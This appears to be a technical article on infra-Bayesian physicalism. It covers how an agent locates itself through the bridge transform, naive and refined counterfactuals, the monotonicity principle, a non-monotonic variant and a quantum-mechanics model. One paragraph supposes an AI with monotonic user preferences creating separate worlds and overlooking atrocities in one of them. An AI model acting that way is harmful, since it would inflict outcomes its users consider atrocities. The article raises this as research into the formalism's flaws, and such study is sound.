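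For the agent to care whether physics runs the game, the method requires it to know the rules and still have Knightian uncertainty about where long games lead. The rules do determine where they lead, because they fix all 512 outputs of T₁, and applying T₁ repeatedly gives the outputs of T₂, T₃ and all the others. But if a hypothesis excluded every computational universe that violates the consequences of the rules, all remaining members of Γ would agree about every game. Every correctly played game would then be admissible in every physical state, even in the universe with nothing but a rock, and the agent would conclude that all the gliders it wants already exist.

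## Locating the agent with the bridge transform, and the monotonicity problem

The agent that wants gliders has to know whether physics runs the Game of Life, and every agent has to know whether physics runs the agent itself. The bridge transform handles both questions in the same way, because the agent's source code is also a program. Let G be that code and h a *history*, the list of the agent's actions and observations so far. G(h) is the computation that produces the next action, and R contains G(h) for every possible history. The agent exists with history h if physics settles the output of G(h).

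Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that enters a red or green room and raises its left or right hand. Two letters describe a computational universe in this example. The first stands for the hand the agent raises when it sees red, and the second for the hand it raises when it sees green.

| What the hypothesis describes | Physical state | Largest α | Where the agent exists |
|---|---|---|---|
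| one red room | left hand up | {LL, LR} | in a red room |
| one green room | left hand up | {LL, RL} | in a green room |
| both rooms | left hand up in red, right hand up in green | {LR} | in both |
| a planet of rocks | rocks | {LL, LR, RL, RR} | nowhere |

The transform therefore locates the agent among its possible experiences rather than in space. An agent that sees a red room doesn't have to rule out the green room or the planet. Its response to red makes no difference under those hypotheses, so they can't affect its choice. Dai's agent in the urn problem ignored the orders that begin with white for the same reason.

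Kosoy and Appel checked their method against the ordinary case of an agent with fixed input and output channels. They translated such an agent's hypotheses into their format and proved that, for any policy, it gives the same expected loss as the old method. The proof excludes worlds where something simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. If Omega simulates a selfish agent, the simulation counts as one of the agent's experiences.

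### Naive and refined counterfactuals

To evaluate a policy π, the agent must work out what follows if its code implements π. After the transform, its belief is a set of contributions on pairs (y, α). The *naive counterfactual* keeps only the contributions that put all their weight on pairs where, according to y, G(h) = π(h) for every history h. The agent scores π by the highest expected loss among these contributions and chooses the policy with the lowest score. This procedure is the UDT rule in a new notation.

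The rule works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own actions. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has a single probability distribution that gives raising its right hand a probability of 1%. The contributions that remain for this action have a total weight of at most 0.01, so its expected loss is at most 0.01, even if raising the right hand would cause a disaster. The agent would favor whichever action it was surest it wouldn't take, much like an agent that plays chicken with the universe. With Knightian uncertainty, the set also contains contributions that put their full weight on raising the right hand, so the disaster counts in full.

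The naive counterfactual has another fault, which concerns memory. Suppose an agent can press a button on Monday, without incurring any loss, to find out whether it lives in world A or world B. On Tuesday it must pull one of two levers. In world A, lever a gives a loss of 0 and lever b gives a loss of 1. In world B, the losses are swapped, and nobody runs the agent on Monday. Instead, a laboratory starts it on Tuesday with fake memories of pressing the button and reading "A". Each world has a weight of one half.

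| Lever pulled after reading "A" | Loss in A | Loss in B, naive | Loss in B, refined | Average, naive | Average, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under the naive counterfactual, the choice of lever also determines what the laboratory's copy does, so the two worlds cancel out and the test is useless to the agent. A simplicity prior contains a world like B for every lesson the agent might learn, so Kosoy and Appel concluded that no guarantee about learning is possible unless the agent can trust its memory.

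The *refined counterfactual* therefore makes the agent responsible only for *instantiated* histories, by requiring G to follow π only on those. A history is instantiated if, in every computational universe in α, G produces each recorded action from the part of the history before it. In world B, physics doesn't determine what G does on Monday, so the history that contains the button press isn't instantiated. The agent treats the copy's lever as an outside event and assumes the worst case for it. This adds a loss of 1 to both options, and the agent pulls lever a.

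Kosoy explained to Filan that sleep or anaesthesia doesn't interrupt a history in this sense, because only the sequence of actions and observations matters. The rule excludes memories of actions that the universe never computed or that the agent wouldn't have taken. But the observations don't have to be accurate. If the agent had really pressed the button in world B and the laboratory had then shown it a false "A", the history would be instantiated and the agent would be responsible for the lever.

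Kosoy and Appel also give the agent a computer for running other programs, and add a similar condition for the computer. If the computer has returned a result that is wrong according to y, the agent isn't responsible for what it does afterwards.

The refinement is designed to miss some matches. The laboratory's copy runs the agent's code and pulling its lever does cause a loss, so a UDT agent would take the copy into account. Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. The one result they offer to support it is that the refined counterfactual for π depends only on what π does after histories that π could produce.

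### Averaging over hypotheses with different physics

The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis before mixing them, because mixing first could obscure the record of a computation. The results are beliefs about pairs (y, α), so the agent can use the same losses and counterfactuals for every hypothesis, whatever its physics.

If hypothesis i has the prior probability ζ(i), the loss of a policy works out as

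L(π) = Σ ζ(i) · Lᵢ(π),

where Lᵢ(π) is the highest expected loss under hypothesis i after the transform and the counterfactual. The agent thus assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages over hypotheses in the ordinary way, as in the last two columns of the table of levers. A hypothesis without the agent adds the same amount for every policy. So, typically, does a hypothesis in which the universe runs the agent with every possible history, because everything then happens whatever the agent does. The hypotheses that influence the choice are those that contain the agent with some histories and not others.

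With a simplicity prior, ζ(i) depends on how many bits it takes to describe the laws of physics and their link to computations, but not on a rule for reading a camera. In the earlier example with a decoding map, the simulated universe outweighed the real one by a factor of 2^1,200 only because its map was shorter. Without maps, two universes with 1,000-bit laws have roughly equal prior weight. Kosoy and Appel say that simulators could still try to influence the agent, but that the agent would no longer be overwhelmingly confident that it is in their simulation.

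The towel on the camera loses its effect too. The condition "all the pixels are black" took about 50 bits to state in terms of observations. In a physical hypothesis, a law that changes at that moment would have to single out the agent's computation from everything else in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this takes about as many bits as the agent's source code, which is 20,000 in the example.

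Kosoy and Appel also use L(π) to score agents, as Kosoy had tried to do in 2014. An agent's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution does at least as well as the agent's. If only one random policy in 1,024 does that well, the agent scores 10 bits. The scorer must know the agent's code to locate the agent in the hypotheses, but the agent doesn't have to know its own code. There is no physicalist counterpart of AIXI, because an uncomputable agent has no code that could appear in R.

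### What a monotonic agent cannot want

The original transform never rules out that a program is running. Because the agent assumes the worst case, this restricts what it can value. Suppose the agent's loss is 1 if a certain program runs and 0 if it doesn't, perhaps because the program simulates someone in pain. The worst-case loss is then 1 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to prevent the program from running.

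For any loss function L, Kosoy and Appel proved that the agent behaves as if it had the loss

L*(y, α) = the highest value of L(y, α′) for any α′ ⊆ α that contains y.

A smaller α means that physics determines the outputs of more computations, so L* can never increase when more of them run. This restriction is the *monotonicity principle*. The table applies it to an agent that wants to be in a green room and to avoid a red one.

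| Rooms in which the agent exists | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| red only | 1 | 1 |
| green only | 0 | 0.6 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer meant existing only in the red room to be worse than not existing, but the agent is indifferent between the two. It is also indifferent to adding a copy in the red room once it has one in the green room. It would create both copies rather than none, although the designer ranked having both below having none.

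For a selfish agent with an ordinary loss over complete lives, Kosoy and Appel suggest a formula like the one for gliders. Each copy of the agent gets the loss of the worst life that could have continued from its last experience, and the agent's loss is the lowest among its copies. If one copy has a loss of 0.2 and another 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.2, and nothing that happens to the second copy can raise it. The choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary, but under any formula that obeys the principle, death is the worst outcome and additional copies never do harm. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and the existence of a separate world is never worse than its nonexistence, however bad that world is.

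People can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing, so the principle seems to misdescribe human preferences. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since nothing in our evolution required us to see our own minds as ordinary parts of the world. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong. Failing that, an agent might treat death as less than the worst case because it can never be certain that death is the end, or we might have to accept the consequences.

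They thought an AI with a monotonic version of its user's preferences would usually still act well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, or if it created several disconnected worlds of which only some were good. An AI that serves several users might have a reason to create such worlds. It could give each user a separate one and overlook that Alice's world contains things Bob considers atrocities.

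Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. In a review a year after publication, she called it the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the framework her best guess about naturalized induction.

One of Kosoy's proposals gives a privileged place to a single agent, such as the user of an AI. Each hypothesis must then include a map from the physical state to the user's actions and observations, and the loss can be any function of these. This removes the monotonicity restriction, but hypotheses again need a bridge rule, which takes extra bits to specify. Kosoy argues that the AI might then believe an unlikely simulation hypothesis, but only one that the user would find equally convincing.

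### The conservative bridge transform

Kosoy later found a version of the framework without the monotonicity principle. Ogren presented it with proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). It begins with a weaker requirement on beliefs. A *computationalist hypothesis* is a set of contributions on pairs (y, α), closed under mixtures, limits and reductions of weight, that meets two conditions:

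1. It puts weight on (y, α) only if y is in α.
2. If we apply any remapping to a member and discard the weight that leaves α, the result is also a member.

Suppose there are three computational universes, and the hypothesis allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}). By the second condition, it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). If it treats an output as compatible with physics, it can't rule out that the output is correct. But it may allow (1, {1, 2, 3}) without allowing (1, {1}), a combination that the monotonicity principle forbids.

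To get such beliefs from physics, Ogren starts with the original transform, which he calls "liberal", and removes the possibilities in which more runs than necessary. He uses the *information order*, in which one contribution ranks above another if we can get from the lower to the higher by moving weight to larger sets α or adding weight. A contribution is *maximal* if no other contribution in the transform ranks above it. The *conservative bridge transform* then takes three steps:

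1. It keeps only the maximal contributions in the original transform.
2. It applies every remapping to them in the same way.
3. It adds all mixtures and limits of the results, and every contribution that has the same or less weight at each point.

The third step reduces weights but doesn't shrink α. Kosoy describes the effect as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The table shows the result for one program with a one-bit output.

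| Allowed pairs | α under the original transform | α under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| (0, a), (1, b) | {0} in state a, {1} in state b | the same |
| (0, a), (1, a) | {0, 1}, {0} or {1} | {0, 1} |
| (0, a) | {0} | {0} |

In the second row, the agent can now be certain that the program isn't running. This lets it dread the red room as its designer intended and care about all its copies instead of only the best-off one. The third row hasn't changed, so a program whose output the hypothesis takes for granted still counts as running in a universe that contains only a rock.

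Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once we drop the physical state. He also proves that the transform is *idempotent*, meaning that if we start from a computationalist hypothesis and use α itself as the physical state, we get the same hypothesis back. Here the transform pairs each physical α with a new set, α′. If α′ contained a universe y′ outside α, a remapping to y′ would produce the forbidden pair (y′, α), so α′ can't extend beyond α. If α′ were smaller than α, the contribution wouldn't be maximal, so the two sets are equal in every maximal contribution. Every computationalist hypothesis is therefore the conservative transform of some belief about computations and physics.

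Intersections and weighted mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. If one program runs exactly when a second returns 0, physics must also determine whether the second returns 0. Ogren regards these results as weak evidence that the concept is natural. He suggests looking for a list of properties that only one transform can have, but he doesn't have such a list, so nobody has shown that this transform is the right one.

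When an agent using the original transform narrows its belief, it only eliminates possibilities. The conservative transform lacks this property. Between the second and third rows of the table, the agent learns only that the output is 0, yet a program goes from certainly not running to certainly running.

Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the maximal contributions in 2021. They expected this to make coarse and detailed descriptions of the same world disagree, as they do for the machine with the random key. If Φ contains only the display, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running. If Φ also contains the key, the program is certainly running. The original transform left the question open for the coarse description, so the more detailed one didn't contradict it. Being able to rule out computations therefore means wrongly ruling out a running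 program whenever the hypothesis omits the relevant detail.

### An agent in a quantum world

Quantum mechanics makes it hard to say which computations the world runs, because an agent that measures a particle may end up in a superposition of having seen different results. In the standard Copenhagen interpretation, measurement collapses the state to a single result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result from the quantum state. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the original transform to a small model without collapse.

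The model has an environment and an agent with a memory tape. At each step the agent observes the environment, writes the result and its next action on the tape, and acts. The computational universe contains only the agent's policy, about which there is complete Knightian uncertainty. A physical state lists the outcomes of all possible measurements on the agent and environment together. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately, and the hypothesis assumes nothing about how the outcomes of different measurements are correlated.

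Let p be the Copenhagen probability that the agent's history belongs to a certain set E, and let P be the highest probability that the universe doesn't run the agent with any history in E. The main theorem is that

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ P ≤ 1 − p.

For the upper bound, it is enough to consider a measurement of the tape. If the tape shows a history in E, it also shows the agent's response to that history, so physics determines the response. The lower bound comes from comparing two policies that differ only on the histories in E. If p is small, the two policies lead to nearly the same quantum state, so no measurement can reliably show which one the agent follows.

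| Copenhagen probability of E | Lower bound on P | Upper bound on P |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85.9% | 99% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 1% |

The two interpretations therefore agree about very likely and very unlikely events but can differ considerably about events in between. In the simplest counterexample, the agent measures a particle that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the agent fails to see 0 with probability 50%, but here P is only 13.4%. The same limit applies to 1, so the universe runs both the agent that sees 0 and the agent that sees 1 with probability at least 73%.

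Kosoy had expected a different result. In 2022 she told Filan, based on a preliminary sketch, that her construction had no multiverse and that several copies of the agent would exist only in unusual experiments on the agent itself. The later article shows that exact agreement with the Copenhagen interpretation fails even for a single ordinary measurement, and describes the result as a form of many-worlds interpretation.

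The difference also affects decisions. Suppose a selfish agent has a loss of 0 if it sees 0 and a loss of 1 if it sees 1. Its expected loss is 0.5 under the Copenhagen interpretation but 0.134 in the new framework, because only the best-off copy counts. Over many steps, the lowest average loss per step approaches the same value in both interpretations if the agent can always get from any observation to any other and each observation fully determines the state of the environment. If the first observation has permanent consequences, the expected losses can remain different.

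In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend measures a particle in a closed laboratory and takes an action that depends on the result, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. The article constructs a case in which the friend wants to minimise a loss that depends on what Wigner sees. If she assumes that her own measurement collapsed the state, she chooses the same action whatever she sees. The new framework instead recommends the policy that is best if the laboratory's state never collapses.

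The model assumes much of what a location criterion should supply. It divides the universe into agent and environment in advance and stipulates that the physics depends on the policy. The theorems hold for both the naive and the refined counterfactual, but several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle, and Ogren lists a non-monotonic version as future research.

### Definition, computation and learning

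For finite sets and a given joint belief, both transforms and both counterfactuals are well defined. The theory for infinite sets is incomplete. Kosoy found that the infinite case requires more than knowing which computational universes are close to each other. She proposes allowing only remappings in which each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones.

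It is less clear where the joint belief comes from. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines how a realistic hypothesis might get it. Γ would include programs that calculate what the laws of physics imply, such as whether the eleventh decimal of some quantity is a 7. The hypothesis would exclude computational universes with blatant contradictions, such as those where the digit is both 7 and 3, and use the rest to set the probabilities of physical events. The agent's connection to those events would come from a "theory of origin", an account of how the laws lead to the existence of something that runs G. Nobody has formalised such a theory, and without one the hypothesis has to state the dependence directly.

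The calculation is enormous even for a small agent. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 349,525 histories after which the agent must act, so Γ has 2^349,525 elements before we include any other program. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty of finding a good policy depends on the prior, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A universal prior makes the problem uncomputable, a resource-limited version makes it computable but requires a great deal of computation, and simple classes of environments may allow efficient algorithms. She had only preliminary results of this kind for beliefs with Knightian uncertainty, and none for the bridge transform.

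The refined counterfactual was supposed to make learning possible, but Kosoy and Appel didn't prove that it does. Kosoy described to Filan the kind of theorem she hoped for: if an experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, with almost no loss to the agent, then the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025, Ogren still considered the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the framework.

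Kosoy has since proposed a definition of successful learning that covers only mathematical facts, because an agent that learns about physics by trial and error may make a mistake it can't undo. During training, the agent runs computations on an internal simulator, then writes a program that controls its behaviour in the world. It learns successfully if, as training continues, its average loss approaches that of the best program it could have written. The definition ignores the side effects of running the simulations, and Kosoy has not yet given an algorithm that provably meets it. She also thinks part of the monotonicity principle will remain in any such theory, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.
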